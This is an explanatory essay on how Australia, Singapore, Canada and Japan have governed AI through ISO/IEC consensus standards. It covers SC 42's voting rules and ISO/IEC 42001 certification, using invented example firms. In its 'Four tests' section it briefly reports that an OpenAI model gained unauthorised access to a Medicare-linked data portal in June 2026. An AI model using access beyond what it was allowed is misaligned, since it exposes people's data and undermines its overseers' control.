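# How middle powers came to rely on international standards to govern AI, and how that choice has fared

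## What middle powers and consensus standards are

International standards for artificial intelligence are technical documents that committees of experts draft and national organisations approve by vote. They are voluntary unless a government or customer requires them. In 2017 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up a joint committee on AI. Since then Australia, Singapore, Canada and Japan have relied on these standards and their own voluntary guidance to govern a technology that companies elsewhere mostly build, and have passed few laws aimed at AI itself. Australia is now changing course. On 10 November 2026 its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced legislation to place enforceable duties on the companies that train the most capable models, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards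 for AI developers* (2026).

### Middle powers

Diplomats and scholars often call these four countries "middle powers" but have never agreed on what the term means. In *The Middle Power Moment*, Patrick (2026) traces it to Giovanni Botero, a sixteenth-century Italian diplomat who identified a class of states between the great and the small that were strong enough to stand without help. Australian and Canadian officials revived the label in the 1940s, when they wanted a larger role for their countries in the new United Nations.

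*Is anyone a middle power?* (Robertson and Carr, 2023) identifies four definitions that have competed since then. The functional definition looks at what a state contributes to international bodies. The hierarchical definition ranks states by economic or military size, but the rankings don't match how the term is used. Canada and Australia usually come between 8th and 15th, far above the middle of 195 states, and scholars almost never include Russia, Brazil or Iran, which rank close by. The behavioural definition picks out states that build coalitions and work through multilateral institutions. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Is Australia a middle power?* points out that this comes close to a tautology, since it defines middle powers by the conduct it was meant to explain. The identity definition covers any state that calls itself a middle power.

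Robertson and Carr compared six self-described middle powers, including Canada and Australia, and concluded that scholars should retire the concept. Higgott (2026) would keep the concept but stop describing middle powers as the "good international citizen", because today they hedge between larger powers issue by issue. Patrick suggests that the category could include most of the G20 apart from the United States and China, which would leave out Singapore.

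Much of that quarrel is about character, but AI governance depends more narrowly on where the models come from. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. It therefore cannot regulate the creation of those models, but its market, regional influence or own rules still give it some leverage over how people deploy them and what developers must demonstrate. Earlier writing on AI had reserved the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. The paper drops the wealth criterion, partly because Kenya and Nigeria were drafting some of the most demanding obligations in its sample. Singapore meets this definition, as do the other three.

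To apply it, they used published estimates to check whether any developer headquartered in the country had trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations by 30 July 2026. That threshold comes from a California statute. Canada is a borderline case. Its company Cohere trains and releases general-purpose models but falls below the threshold, so one large training run could take Canada out of the category even if nothing else about the country changed. Oddly, the headquarters rule also makes Britain a middle power, even though Google DeepMind, whose parent is American, has its head office in London.

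Still, the definition identifies a problem these governments share: each must govern, as Schwab and colleagues put it, "models built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax". "Cannot" is a little strong, since Australia's planned law would cover every frontier company operating in the country, wherever it is based. But Australia's leverage over those companies would come from access to its market, and it makes up less than 2 per cent of the world economy. The Department of Finance's *Best Practice Handbook* gives that figure as a reason to use other people's standards.

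### Consensus standards and the bodies that write them

Electropedia (2013), the IEC's online vocabulary, reproduces the formal definition of a standard: a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Under the ISO/IEC directives, consensus requires committees to resolve substantial objections, so a majority cannot simply override a serious objector. This process takes time, but it gives the finished text wide support.

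ISO covers most subjects, and the IEC covers electrical and electronic technology. They share responsibility for information technology, including AI, through a joint technical committee whose subcommittee, SC 42, writes the AI standards. Each member of ISO and the IEC represents a country. Standards Australia describes itself in its *Standards Hub Release Notes* as Australia's representative on both bodies. The Standards Council of Canada, the Japanese Industrial Standards Committee and Enterprise Singapore hold the equivalent seats at ISO. These national standards bodies vote on each draft as it moves through its stages.

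A national body decides how to vote by convening a "mirror committee", which follows the international committee's work. The mirror committee brings stakeholders together to settle a national position, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Discerning signal from noise* (2023), a white paper for the Canadian council. Once the international text is final, the national body can publish it at home under its own prefix, such as AS in Australia.

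Governments can take part in this process, but they do not run it. Companies supply much of the expertise. As a result, standards often grow out of what developers and deployers need, which may differ from what regulators need. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business federation that wants governments to use standards more, concedes this in *AI governance and standards* (2025).

Standards also differ in what they specify. A bicycle helmet standard specifies how hard a blow the helmet must withstand. A management system standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for AI, specifies how an organisation must run its processes, including what its managers must assess, record and review.

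### Certification and accreditation

A firm that wants to prove it follows a standard usually seeks certification. ISO defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. Accreditation is another body's formal recognition that the certifying body itself works to international standards.

ISO neither certifies companies nor accredits certifiers, so a company that advertises itself as "certified by ISO" is wrong. In Australia, the Joint Accreditation System of Australia and New Zealand accredits the certifiers, while the National Association of Testing Authorities accredits laboratories and other testing bodies. In Canada, the Standards Council is both the national standards body and the leading accreditor. An international association, the Global Accreditation Cooperation, links the national accreditors. A certificate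 from Melbourne can carry weight in Tokyo because these accreditors recognise each other's work.

This chain has two gaps that matter later. First, accreditation is voluntary, so a firm can buy a certificate from an auditor nobody has checked. ISO notes that such an auditor is not necessarily bad, though a buyer has less evidence to judge it by. Second, a certificate for a management system standard is evidence about the firm's processes, and a firm with orderly processes can still ship an unsafe model.

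### How much force a government can give a standard

A standard has no legal force of its own. In Australia a firm must comply with one only where a regulation, statute or contract refers to it, as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Do all products have to meet Australian standards* explains. Governments therefore choose how much force to give a standard. An invented firm, Carrick Triage, shows what each choice changes. It has forty staff in Adelaide and sells hospitals software that sorts referral letters by urgency. The software runs on a model rented from an American frontier developer. Carrick has heard of ISO/IEC 42001 but has not yet acted on it.

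Suppose first that the government only recommends the standard. Carrick can ignore the recommendation without facing action from a regulator. Its only legal risk is a claim for misleading conduct under ordinary consumer law if it advertises that it follows the standard when it does not. Practices that a government publishes and recommends on these terms are called voluntary guardrails.

Next, a state health department writes the standard into its tenders. Carrick can still decline and keep selling to private clinics, but it now needs a certificate to bid for public hospital contracts. If it wins and then lets the certificate lapse, the department can enforce the contract. For a company this size, that may be reason enough to get certified, because public hospitals are most of its market. The ICC favours procurement because it draws in small firms that take no part in standards committees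 and may not know the standards exist.

Conformity with the standard can also serve as evidence of due care. If Carrick's software ranks an urgent cancer referral as routine and the patient sues, a court will ask whether the company took reasonable care, and Carrick can produce its audits and risk assessments as evidence that it did. Conformity helps the company's defence and the lack of it hurts, but neither settles the case. A regulator can strengthen the effect by announcing in advance that it will count conformity in a firm's favour.

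Carrick's position changes much more sharply when a law refers to the standard. If a regulation requires suppliers of medical triage software to conform to ISO/IEC 42001, failure to conform may itself be a breach, even if no patient is harmed. Australian workplace safety law already requires conformity with a small number of standards, and Safe Work Australia (2023) warns that failure to conform to these may break the law. There is no general requirement to conform to the others. The Department of Finance advises officials not to make standards mandatory by default. When they need a mandatory standard, it advises them to use the international text unless they can show that it does not suit Australia, and to accept several standards side by side where possible. World Trade Organization rules also oblige Australia to base technical regulations for goods on international standards wherever possible.

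Whoever drafts such a regulation must also decide whether to name a particular edition of the standard. If the regulation names the 2023 edition, Carrick's duty stays the same until Australia amends the regulation. If it names the standard "as in force from time to time", which the handbook calls ambulatory referencing, Carrick's legal duty changes automatically whenever an international committee revises the standard.

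The last device is a presumption of conformity. Parliament writes the duty in general terms, for instance that suppliers must control risks to patients, and a public authority lists standards that satisfy it. If Carrick meets a listed standard, the regulator takes it to have met the duty unless someone shows otherwise. Carrick may use its own method instead, but then it has to prove that the method works. A presumption therefore leaves the firm more freedom than a direct mandate does, although the duty itself is binding (a regulator or court can enforce it). Standards New Zealand's *Regulations and standards* describes a similar arrangement, in which a cited standard is an "acceptable solution" or "means of compliance".

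The European Union relies heavily on this device, but its AI Act grants the presumption only for compliance with harmonised standards, which European bodies draft and the EU then lists in its Official Journal. Schwab and colleagues stress that a model provider may cite a code of practice to demonstrate compliance but gains no presumption by doing so. The ICC adds that an ISO standard stays voluntary in Europe unless the European standards bodies adopt it. Carrick could therefore hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and get no legal credit for it in Berlin.

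All of these devices, as used here, apply to Carrick. They affect the American company that trained the underlying model only if Carrick passes the requirements on by contract, and a forty-person customer cannot dictate terms to a frontier developer.

### Four things Australians call a standard

Australian debate about AI uses the one word for documents with very different authors and effects.

| Name | Who writes it | Whom it binds |
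|---|---|---|
| AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | SC 42; Standards Australia publishes the local edition | Nobody, until a law or contract refers to it |
| Voluntary AI Safety Standard (2024) | The federal government | Nobody |
| Online safety industry standard for "designated internet services" (2024) | The eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator | Suppliers of the services it covers |
| Australian Standards for AI (announced July 2026) | The government, for parliament to enact | On present plans, large data centres and frontier developers, among others |

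Only the first is a consensus standard. The government's Voluntary AI Safety Standard is a set of voluntary guardrails that no national bodies voted on. It borrows from the first. The Tech Council of Australia, an industry association, told its members that the adopted ISO/IEC text was the most important influence on the government's document, alongside a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

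The online safety standard is law, and it is one of only five binding instruments in which Schwab and colleagues found a definition of general-purpose AI or a similar concept. But its duties fall on suppliers of internet services, so a company that trains a model and leaves others to build services on it can fall outside the standard.

The planned Australian Standards for AI are the most likely to mislead. They are a body of legislation, but a reader who hears that Australia will make AI standards mandatory might expect the government to make ISO/IEC 42001 compulsory. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* (2026), a new office is responsible for designing and legislating them, with requirements on energy, water and copyright. The governing Australian Labor Party's *AI in Australia's interests* focuses on data centres, which would have to underwrite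 their own new power supply. *Five decisions that will define Australia's AI future* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth, describes the plan as much broader than the safety guardrails for high-risk AI that the government considered in 2024. The frontier duties of November are part of the same package, according to Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*.

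The word "standard" is also used for narrower documents, such as the "AI technical standard" that Australia's federal Digital Transformation Agency issued to guide public service agencies in their own use of AI (DTA, 2025).

### Four tests

Governments had reasons to prefer consensus standards. Years before AI was a concern, ISO's *Brand new tools for public policy* (2014) presented them to policymakers as ready-made solutions with international support. Whether they have served middle powers well in AI depends on four questions, which may have different answers.

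A country's control over its own rules comes first, because a government that relies on an international standard shares authority over it with every other member of the committee. When the committee revises a standard cited in a country's law, can that country's legislature or regulator decide whether the revision takes effect there?

The Department of Finance and the ICC both emphasize compatibility across borders more than any other benefit, and countries with small markets have the most to gain from it. Carrick, for example, could avoid paying for a second audit if a hospital in Singapore, Toronto or Osaka accepted its Australian certificate.

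Middle powers have a harder time influencing frontier developers with voluntary documents than with binding law, and most of what they have written is voluntary. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 per cent of the provisions they mapped were in binding law. Has any frontier developer changed or delayed a model because of a standard or guideline that a middle power adopted?

The remaining concern is whether standards can be set quickly enough to address catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass casualties or a lasting loss of human control over an AI system. The ICC accepts that standards-setting is often slow compared with AI development, but argues that standards can still respond faster than regulation. Legislation is slow too. In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Xinhua reported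 that the government commissioned a review in September and accepted its eighteen recommendations in November. The government was still preparing the law in December. It is unclear how quickly a government could order a developer to act if a model did something far worse.

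## 2017 to 2022: An international committee begins writing AI standards

JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology, resolved to create SC 42 at its 2017 plenary in Vladivostok, according to its own history (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). It named an American, Wael William Diab, as chair. ANSI's *National Experts Sought for New Standards Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) went out to American specialists in January 2018 and quoted Diab describing SC 42 as the first standards committee to look at "the full AI IT ecosystem".

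When ISO's management board considered the proposal in November 2017, it excluded "societal concerns" from the committee's work. The delegates who met in Beijing in April 2018 asked the board to lift the exclusion, and it agreed. ISO and the IEC then finished ratifying the committee in May 2018, as ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) recounts. If the exclusion had stood, SC 42 might have kept to vocabulary and data, and governments looking for help with bias or accountability would have had little reason to wait for its standards.

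### Who votes and who runs the committee

Each country has one vote, so Japan's counts the same as Luxembourg's or China's. A national standards body joins a committee either as a participating member, which must vote on its drafts, or as an observer, which may comment and attend. An early membership list for ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 shows 22 participating members, including Australia, Canada, Japan, the United States and China, and 14 observers, including Singapore. By December 2020 the committee had 31 participating members and 16 observers, and by September 2025 it had 49 and 26.

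Observers on a committee can vote on the two late drafts of each standard it writes, and so can every other national body. Singapore could therefore vote on SC 42's standards before it became a participating member, though its vote counted in only one of the two tests described below.

ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, holds the secretariat, which prepares drafts for circulation and collects comments. The rules require the secretariat and the chair to set national positions aside, and the chair has no vote. But the chair decides when members have reached consensus. An objector with a serious complaint has a right to a hearing and a good-faith attempt at resolution, but no veto. ISO lists Diab as chair until the end of 2027, so one person will have judged consensus for the committee's first decade. The dispute over whether the largest countries and companies dominate such committees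 grew louder later.

Middle powers got some of the posts that shape a standard's text. Paul Cotton of Canada convened the working group on foundational standards, which took on ISO/IEC 42001. Fumihiro Maruyama of Japan led the work on use cases from its start as a study group in 2018. Convenors, like chairs, are supposed to set aside their nationality, so these posts brought early access to drafts and some influence over the agenda, but no extra votes.

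### One document from proposal to publication

ISO/IEC 38507 gives boards of directors guidance on governing their organisation's use of AI. SC 42 wrote it jointly with SC 40, the subcommittee for IT governance. In October 2018, SC 42 had insisted that it would support the project only if it had the administrative lead. The joint group first met face to face in Dublin in April 2019.

| Stage | What happens | What the draft needs to move on | Target for ISO/IEC 38507 |
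|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote, normally over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of votes, and experts from at least five members | Complete before April 2019 |
| Preparatory | A working group writes successive drafts | Agreement in the group that the text is ready | |
| Committee | National bodies comment, by default for 8 weeks | Consensus, as the chair judges it | 27 April 2020 |
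| Enquiry | All national bodies may vote, over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 16 November 2020 |
| Approval | All national bodies may vote on the final draft, over 6 weeks under the 2026 rules | The same two thresholds | 2 August 2021 |
| Publication | The offices in Geneva correct errors and publish | | 22 November 2021 |

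A country can change a standard most at the committee stage. National bodies send in written comments, and the committee must respond to every one. If members still disagree, the working group revises the text and circulates it again. By the approval stage, a national body can vote against the final draft but cannot change its technical content, and ISO and the IEC hold its suggestions for the next edition.

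Publication slipped into early 2022, three years after the Dublin meeting. That was respectable for the time. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Supplement 2019* (2019), which set SC 42's rules at the time, let a committee choose a track of 18, 24, 36 or 48 months from a project's approval to its publication. SC 42's basic vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, took longer. Its first working draft dates from 2018, experts were still replacing five definitions of "artificial intelligence" with one in April 2019, and it came out in 2022.

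ISO and the IEC have since tightened the timetable. A letter from ISO (2026) told committees that from 5 October 2026 a single limit would replace the four tracks. A project must now reach the approval stage within 36 months, with one extension of up to 12 months, or the Geneva offices cancel it automatically. In ISO27001security's *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*, a long-time member of the sister committee on information security warns that a national body could now block a text it dislikes, without winning a vote, by prolonging the argument until time runs out. The writer calls this opinion "somewhat cynical", and it is a prediction about rules that are two months old.

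### How middle powers can pass or block a text

Take the early membership, with 22 participating members and 14 observers, and suppose that SC 42 puts an enquiry draft to the vote. All the participating members vote, and so do six observers, which makes 28 votes. The draft must pass two tests, which ISO/IEC (2026) kept in the new directives:

- Two-thirds of the participating members' votes must be in favour. Two-thirds of 22 is 14.7, so the draft needs 15.
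- No more than a quarter of all the votes may be against. A quarter of 28 is 7, so an eighth "no" defeats it.

Australia, Canada, Japan and Singapore oppose the draft. Their four votes are not enough to block it, so they recruit South Korea, Switzerland, New Zealand and Norway. Five of the eight are participating members, which leaves 17 of the 22 participating members' votes, or 77 per cent, in favour, and the draft passes the first test. It fails the second because eight of all 28 votes, or 28.6 per cent, are against. If the three observers in the group (Singapore, New Zealand and Norway) had not voted, only five of 25 votes would have been against and the draft would have passed.

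Abstentions are not counted, so blocking is easier when few countries care. Starting a project is easier too. Only participating members vote on a proposal, and there is no quarter rule. If ten of the 22 abstain, eight of the remaining 12 votes are enough to approve the project. Australia, Canada and Japan would then need five allies, and five of the eight countries would have to supply experts. Most small delegations find it harder to supply experts than to win votes.

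The committee's growth has diluted all of this. With 49 participating members voting and no observers, it would take 13 votes against to block the same draft.

A blocking group also has less power than it seems to. A vote against counts only if technical comments accompany it, so a government that objects on policy grounds has to put its objection in technical terms. The committee can also rework a defeated draft as a technical specification, a lesser document whose only voting requirement is approval by two-thirds of the participating members. In the example, the 17 countries in favour could publish the text that way over the objections of the other eight.

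Countries that lose a vote can still choose their own national standards, because these rules don't require them to adopt international ones. Trade law adds some pressure to do so, which becomes important later.

### The quicker routes

A technical specification can contain requirements, and it suits a subject that is still changing. It skips the enquiry vote, which is open to every national body, and goes from the working group to a single eight-week ballot of participating members. This saves time but leaves other countries without a vote. The rules also allow two technical specifications to offer competing solutions, so a regulator may not find a single agreed method to cite.

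A publicly available specification is quicker still. The committee may issue one to meet an urgent market need if a simple majority of participating members approves, but it lapses after six years unless the committee converts it into another type of document. A technical report also needs only a simple majority, and it can contain information but not requirements.

SC 42 relied heavily on technical reports at first. In October 2018 it approved its first three projects on trustworthiness, all technical reports, which covered bias, the robustness of neural networks and trustworthiness in general. The next April, a year after getting permission to work on ethical and societal concerns, it approved a technical report giving an overview of them. These reports collected knowledge that later standards could use, but they set no requirements that anyone could conform to. A government that wanted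 its law to refer to a rule on bias would not have found one in them.

The fast track sent a document that another organisation had already written straight to the enquiry vote, skipping the proposal and committee stages. JTC 1 ran a parallel scheme for approved industry consortia. In October 2026 a single "adoption process" replaced both. The committee now votes over four weeks on whether to consider the outside text, and the usual enquiry vote follows. If comments show that the text needs immediate changes, the adoption stops, unless the document's owner has agreed to let it go back through the ordinary stages.

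This serves a middle power poorly unless it already likes the text. It loses the comment stage, where it has the most influence, and can only accept or refuse a finished document. The organisation that wrote the document may also keep control of later revisions, although each revision has to go through the adoption votes again.

### What the four governments did meanwhile

All four issued their own AI documents in 2019 rather than wait for SC 42, which then had little to offer beyond drafts. Most of these documents were voluntary.

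Singapore's guidance was the most practical. Its Personal Data Protection Commission published the *Model AI Governance Framework* in January 2019 and a second edition a year later. The framework rests on two principles: decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI systems should be human-centric. It turns these into advice on internal responsibilities, human involvement, data and model management, and dealing with customers. To decide how closely a person should supervise a system, a company weighs how likely harm is and how severe it would be. An online shop can let software recommend groceries without supervision. At Carrick Triage, the invented Adelaide firm that sorts hospital referrals, a clinician should confirm each ranking, because ranking a cancer referral as routine could lead to a death. A companion self-assessment guide, published in 2020, gave firms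 questions to work through. Companies could use all this immediately, but they had no auditor to check their answers and no reason to expect customers abroad to recognise them.

The Japanese government began with values, adopting the *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* in March 2019. They cover seven subjects, including privacy, security, fair competition and education. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry then developed a method, which it called "agile governance", in reports published in 2020 and 2021. The ministry reasoned that detailed rules about a fast-moving technology soon go out of date, so the law should set the goal, such as keeping pedestrians safe from delivery robots, and leave the means to guidelines and standards that experts can revise. Companies and regulators then repeatedly analyse the risks, set goals, design and run the system, and evaluate the results, changing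 the goals if circumstances have changed.

In 2021 the ministry concluded that Japan did not, for the moment, need binding requirements for AI across all sectors. It also published voluntary guidelines on putting the principles into practice, and revised them within about six months. An international standard that takes three years to write is much less agile. The approach depends on someone updating the voluntary guidance quickly enough, and in these years the ministry did that itself.

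Australia published eight voluntary AI ethics principles in November 2019, including fairness, reliability and safety, and people's ability to contest a decision. They followed a discussion paper by Data61, the digital research arm of the national science agency, and a few large companies agreed to try them out. The principles set out goals for firms but included very little practical guidance on how to meet them.

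Standards were supposed to fill that gap. In March 2020 Standards Australia published *An Artificial Intelligence Standards Roadmap: Making Australia's Voice Heard*, which the federal industry department had commissioned. It recommended that Australia put more people, including government experts, into the mirror committee that follows SC 42, so that Australian concerns would get into international texts while they were still drafts. This made sense because one well-prepared expert can rewrite a clause in the working group, whereas one vote in twenty or thirty has little effect at the enquiry stage. The plan also depended on somebody continuing to pay for the experts, who are mostly volunteers on their employers' time.

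Unlike the other three, Canada set binding rules for its own government's use of automated decision-making. The Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in April 2019, and federal departments had to comply a year later. Before a department uses software to make or support a decision about a person, it must complete an impact assessment, a questionnaire whose score places the system in one of four levels. Higher levels carry more duties. The software may decide alone at the lowest level, but a human must make the final decision at the top two. Departments must also tell people that they are dealing with an automated system and explain the outcome.

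In the same year the CIO Strategy Council, which the Standards Council of Canada accredits to write national standards, published CAN/CIOSC 101:2019 on the ethical design and use of automated decision systems. It sets minimum requirements that any public or private organisation can choose to follow.

The two Canadian documents cover similar ground, but only the directive was binding. Departments had to follow it because it came from the body that oversees their management and spending, while a bank could ignore the standard without breaking any rule. Canada had its national consensus standard four years before SC 42's management system standard appeared, which shows how much time a country can save when it doesn't have to negotiate with others. But a company in Osaka or Singapore had no particular reason to accept a Canadian standard.

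### The case for standards in 2019

The fullest argument for relying on international bodies came from Peter Cihon, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019). Cihon was concerned more with global coordination than with any one country's interests. He argued that AI research crosses borders, so national rules can miss much of it, and that governments that fear falling behind have a reason to be lax about safety. ISO, the IEC and similar bodies already had procedures for reaching agreement among experts from rival countries. Cihon also credited them with spreading cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries and with safety standards in industries as dangerous as nuclear power.

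Such standards are voluntary, but Cihon argued that other institutions enforce them. Large buyers demand certificates from suppliers, governments write standards into contracts and regulations, and trade rules push states towards the international versions. This argument is convincing for a company like Carrick, which depends on a few big customers, but weaker for one whose customers have no other supplier.

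Cihon saw a version of this problem. The paper described SC 42's work as mainly about making markets work efficiently, while a separate programme at the IEEE, an engineers' association, concentrated on ethics. It judged neither likely to produce safety specifications for fundamental research or encourage caution about releasing new systems. The leading AI laboratories that said they worried about such things were largely absent from the committees, and Cihon urged them to join and to develop their own safety practices into standards. This advice implies that the value of relying on standards depends on whether the most advanced developers take part, which neither the Australian nor the Canadian government could compel.

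Other sceptics criticised the principles that governments were publishing at the same time. Brent Mittelstadt, also at Oxford, argued in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) that AI developers lack much of what makes medical ethics work, such as a formal duty to the people they affect, tested methods for turning principles into practice, and professional bodies that can strike off offenders. Standards might supply the methods, but they could not create the duty or enforce it through punishment. At the end of 2022, SC 42 had still not published a standard against which an auditor could certify a company's management of AI.

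## 2023: The first AI standard a company can be certified against

SC 42 closed that gap with ISO/IEC 42001, published on 18 December 2023, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023). It is a management system standard that any organisation providing or using AI can apply, whatever its size. India's national edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), reproduces the international text unchanged.

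Quayside Talent, an invented company, shows what the standard involves. It has 200 staff in Singapore and sells employers software that ranks job applicants. It trained the ranking model itself, and its staff use a rented language model to draft emails to customers. In January 2026 a bank, its largest customer, asks Quayside to get certified before the contract comes up for renewal.

### What the clauses require

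The standard's requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which have the same titles as clauses 4 to 10 of ISO 9001 (quality management) and ISO/IEC 27001 (information security). A company that already follows either standard can extend its existing audits and records to AI.

| Clause | What the company must do | What Quayside does |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Work out its role, whose expectations matter and which activities the system covers | Covers the ranking software and the email tool |
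| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy, provide resources and assign responsibility | The chief executive signs a policy and puts one manager in charge |
| 6. Planning | Assess risks and impacts, choose controls and set objectives | Ranks unfair rejection of applicants as its most serious risk |
| 7. Support | Provide competent people, communication and records | Trains support staff to recognise complaints about bias |
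| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments at intervals and when significant changes arise | Reassesses the model before each retraining |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, conduct internal audits and review the system with top management | An employee from finance audits the engineering team |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures, deal with their causes and keep improving the system | Traces a run of bad rankings to old training data and changes its data checks |

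Clause 6, the most important, requires Quayside to first write down criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Quayside then identifies its risks, estimates how likely and how serious each one is, compares them with the criteria and decides which to treat first. The assessment must consider consequences for individuals and societies as well as for the company. Next, Quayside chooses controls, which are measures that change a risk or keep it in check, and records them in a "statement of applicability". Finally, its own managers approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.

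The standard also requires a separate impact assessment, which covers the people a system affects. Losing the bank's contract is a risk to Quayside, while a qualified applicant who never gets an interview has suffered an impact, even if Quayside loses nothing. The company must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. It must document the result and take it into account in the risk assessment, but it doesn't have to publish it.

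Internal audits then check whether the company follows the standard and its own rules. The company decides how often to hold them and must choose auditors who can be objective. When something fails, the company has to correct it, look for the cause and check whether the same thing could happen elsewhere.

### The annex of controls

Annex A lists 38 controls in nine areas, including AI policy, data and relations with suppliers. None is automatically compulsory. A company compares its own controls with the list to check that it has not missed any it needs, and justifies each one it includes or leaves out. It can also design its own controls. Annex B gives guidance on each listed control, and a company may depart from it without explaining why.

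Control A.5.2 calls for a process for assessing an AI system's impacts. Under the guidance, organisations should consider whether a system affects people's legal position or life opportunities, their physical or psychological well-being, human rights, or society more widely. Software that ranks job applicants clearly affects life opportunities, so Quayside's procedure has to settle when an assessment takes place, who carries it out and what the company does with the result. An assessment can trigger a review or an approval step, but the guidance doesn't name any impact so severe that a company must abandon the product.

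Control A.6.2.4 requires a company to define how it will test a system and specify criteria for using those tests. The guidance lists acceptable error rates and release criteria among the things to decide. Suppose Quayside decides that its software must shortlist qualified women at no less than 90 per cent of the rate for qualified men. It tests the software on 400 qualified applicants of each sex, and the software shortlists 300 of the men and 252 of the women. The women's rate of 63 per cent is only 84 per cent of the men's rate of 75 per cent, so the software fails.

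A competitor with identical results would pass if it had set its limit at 80 per cent. Both companies could conform to the standard. Quayside wouldn't have to withdraw the software, since the guidance tells a company that misses its criteria to "reconsider or manage the deficiencies". An auditor could object if Quayside had ignored the risk of discrimination altogether, but the standard contains no figure that would justify rejecting 80 per cent.

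Control A.8.4 requires a plan for telling users about incidents. The standard sets no deadline, but according to the guidance, laws and contracts may determine which incidents a company must report, to whom and how quickly. The control also covers only users, and Quayside's users are employers. If a fault pushes thousands of applicants to the bottom of the rankings, the control requires a plan for informing the bank but not the applicants. Control A.8.3 gives affected people a way to report harm, but they would first have to find out about it.

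### The documents around it

ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 vocabulary standard, is the only other document that a company must read as part of ISO/IEC 42001. It defines terms such as "AI provider" and "AI producer", and those roles affect which controls a company needs.

ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance on risk management. Quayside could use it to decide how much risk to accept and where to look for risks, such as poor training data or too much automation. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives similar guidance on impact assessments. Neither contains requirements that an auditor could check.

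ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for auditors, adds AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Every auditor must know something about AI, and the team as a whole must understand the company's technology and be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to a weakness in the management system. ISO (2025) published it in July 2025, nineteen months after ISO/IEC 42001, the standard it supports.

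Certifiers issued the first ISO/IEC 42001 certificates before there were common international rules on how much their auditors needed to know about AI. BSI (2024), the British standards organisation, announced its first certificate in October 2024. Singapore began accrediting certifiers on 17 February 2025, according to the Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025).

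### How Quayside gets its certificate

Quayside spends the first half of 2026 writing its policy, assessing its risks and conducting an internal audit. It can hire a consultant for this work, but not from the body that will certify it. India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces the rules in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). They bar a certifier from advising its AI clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management, and from conducting their internal audits.

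The length of the audit depends on how many people work on AI, in full-time equivalents. Quayside counts 36 engineers and product staff. Another 24 people in support and IT spend half their hours on AI, which adds 12, and contractors add the equivalent of four full-time jobs, for a total of 52. *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, by the audit firm Sensiba, includes a table taken from ISO/IEC 42006. In it, a producer of AI with 46 to 65 people needs 10 auditor days, and a client with several roles needs 13. Quayside both produces AI and uses AI made by others, so it budgets for 13 auditor days, or about six and a half working days for a team of two.

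That is long for an audit in this field. *Ermittlung von Auditzeiten für die Auditierung von QMS* (2016), a German guide to audit times, allows nine days for a first ISO 9001 audit of a company with 176 to 275 staff. Quayside's AI audit takes longer, even though it covers only a quarter of the workforce.

If the certifier charges S$2,000 to S$3,000 a day, the first audit costs S$26,000 to S$39,000. If the two yearly follow-up visits take four days each, the three-year total is 21 days, or S$42,000 to S$63,000. Consultants and Quayside's own staff time would be extra, and for a first certificate they could easily cost more than the auditors.

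The audit has two stages. In stage 1, in August, the auditors review the documents and check whether Quayside is ready. Before then, Quayside must tell the certifier which records, source code or data it wants to withhold as confidential. The certifier decides whether it can do a proper audit without them. If it can't, the audit waits until the two agree on access.

Stage 2, in October, checks whether Quayside does what its documents describe. The auditors interview staff, watch them work and examine a sample of records. They find that in February the company released an update without running the fairness test that its own procedure requires, and they class this as a major nonconformity. They also find that two training records are missing, which they class as a minor nonconformity. They may not suggest solutions, because that would be consulting.

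The certifier can issue a certificate only after it verifies that Quayside has corrected the major problem. For the missing records, an accepted plan to fix them is enough. If the certifier can't verify the major correction within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat that stage. Quayside fixes its release procedure in November. People who took no part in the audit then review the file and grant the certificate on 1 December 2026, eleven months after the bank's request.

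The certificate lasts three years if Quayside passes its surveillance audits, which are smaller yearly checks. The first must take place by 1 December 2027 and the next during 2028. A recertification audit of the whole system must be complete before 1 December 2029. The certifier can also visit at short notice to investigate a complaint, and must suspend the certificate if Quayside refuses its yearly audit or persistently fails to meet the requirements.

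### What the certificate proves

The bank benefits from knowing that independent auditors have checked a sample of Quayside's work and found that the company assesses its risks, keeps records, assigns responsibility and broadly follows its own procedures. After February's untested update, the audit also forced Quayside to change how it releases software.

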